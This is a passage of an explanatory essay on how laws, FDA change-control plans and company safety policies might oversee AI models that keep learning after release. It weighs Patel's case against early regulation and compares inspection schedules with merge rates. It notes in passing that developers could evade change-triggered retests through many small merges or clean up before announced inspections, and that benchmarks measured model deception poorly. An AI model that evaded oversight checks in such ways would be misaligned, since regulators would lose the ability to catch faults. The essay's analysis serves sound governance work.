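California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must explain how they decide which modifications are substantial, so each company largely sets its own standard. The Mint column warns that small models could acquire dangerous skills through learning while staying below the computing thresholds that trigger regulation. SB 53 partly addresses this by counting the computation used in later training as well as in the original run. New York's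 similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, as Mondaq reported.

The US Food and Drug Administration has rules designed for this problem. The maker of a medical device that uses machine learning can submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. Once the agency approves the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. The plan also states whether a change will reach every device or only those at one site, a distinction similar to that between a shared model and a fork. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) cites the joint principles for such plans that the FDA, Health Canada and the British regulator issued in 2023. Such a plan works for a device that reads heart scans because the device has one job with a measurable error rate. A developer might write one for a pool that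 learned only to use spreadsheets, but not for a pool that learned all kinds of tasks.

Developers have also made their own rules. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full assessment when a model had become notably more capable, or when six months' worth of further training and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now relies more on published risk reports. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered small updates if they brought unexpectedly large gains in capability. The company has to measure every update to find out which ones those are.

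### Is it too early to regulate?

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel calls it a mistake to lock in safety regulation now. Many proposals assume that a developer trains a model, tests it and then releases it. If the model changes daily, he argues, the moment between training and release will no longer be special, and a law built around it will entrench an outdated approach. He also argues that nobody knows what the technology will look like in a year, let alone ten. If governments want to evaluate AI companies, he would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections.

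He is right about laws that require one test before release and nothing afterwards. But the rules in Europe and California already apply to models that have changed substantially, and the European code adds a fixed schedule. His own proposal would also be regulation, and somebody would have to give the inspectors their powers. So his argument is stronger as a criticism of testing only before release than as a case against having any law.

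He may also overstate how completely the special moment will disappear. If copies change their own weights during every conversation, there will be no single version to test. But if the copies' learning is merged once a day, each merge produces a definite new version, and the developer chooses when to release it. Cursor still tests at this point, even though its cycle takes only five hours. A law could tie its requirements to the merge.

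Patel's objection does reveal a weakness in rules triggered by substantial change. A developer making 365 merges a year could honestly say that none was substantial, even if the December model had little in common with the January one. Inspections on fixed dates would catch that gradual change, but the developer would create and replace many versions between inspections.

| Time between inspections | Weekly merges | Daily merges | Merges every five hours |
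|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 4 | 30 | 144 |
| Three months | 13 | 91 | 437 |
| Six months | 26 | 182 | 874 |

A fault could enter the model the day after an inspection and do damage for almost three months before the next one. If inspection dates were announced, the developer could also clean up problems beforehand. Inspectors could avoid some of this by arriving unannounced and choosing which past versions to test, if the developer were required to keep them.

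Scheduled tests and retests after a material change therefore work best together, with change measured from the last fully tested version. Lawmakers could require both but leave regulators to set the tests and the amount of change that triggers a retest, and to revise them as they learn how merging affects safety. Writing today's benchmarks into law would be unwise, given how badly the eight standard questions measured deception.

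Waiting to legislate is also risky, because laws can take years to apply. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and some duties for high-risk systems won't apply until 2028. If legislators start only once companies are merging daily, the models may go through a thousand versions before anyone inspects them. Regulators could use some powers whatever form continual learning takes, including access to past versions and to records of what went into each merge. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also recommends keeping such records, because after an accident investigators will need to know whether the fault came from the original training or from something the model learned after deployment.
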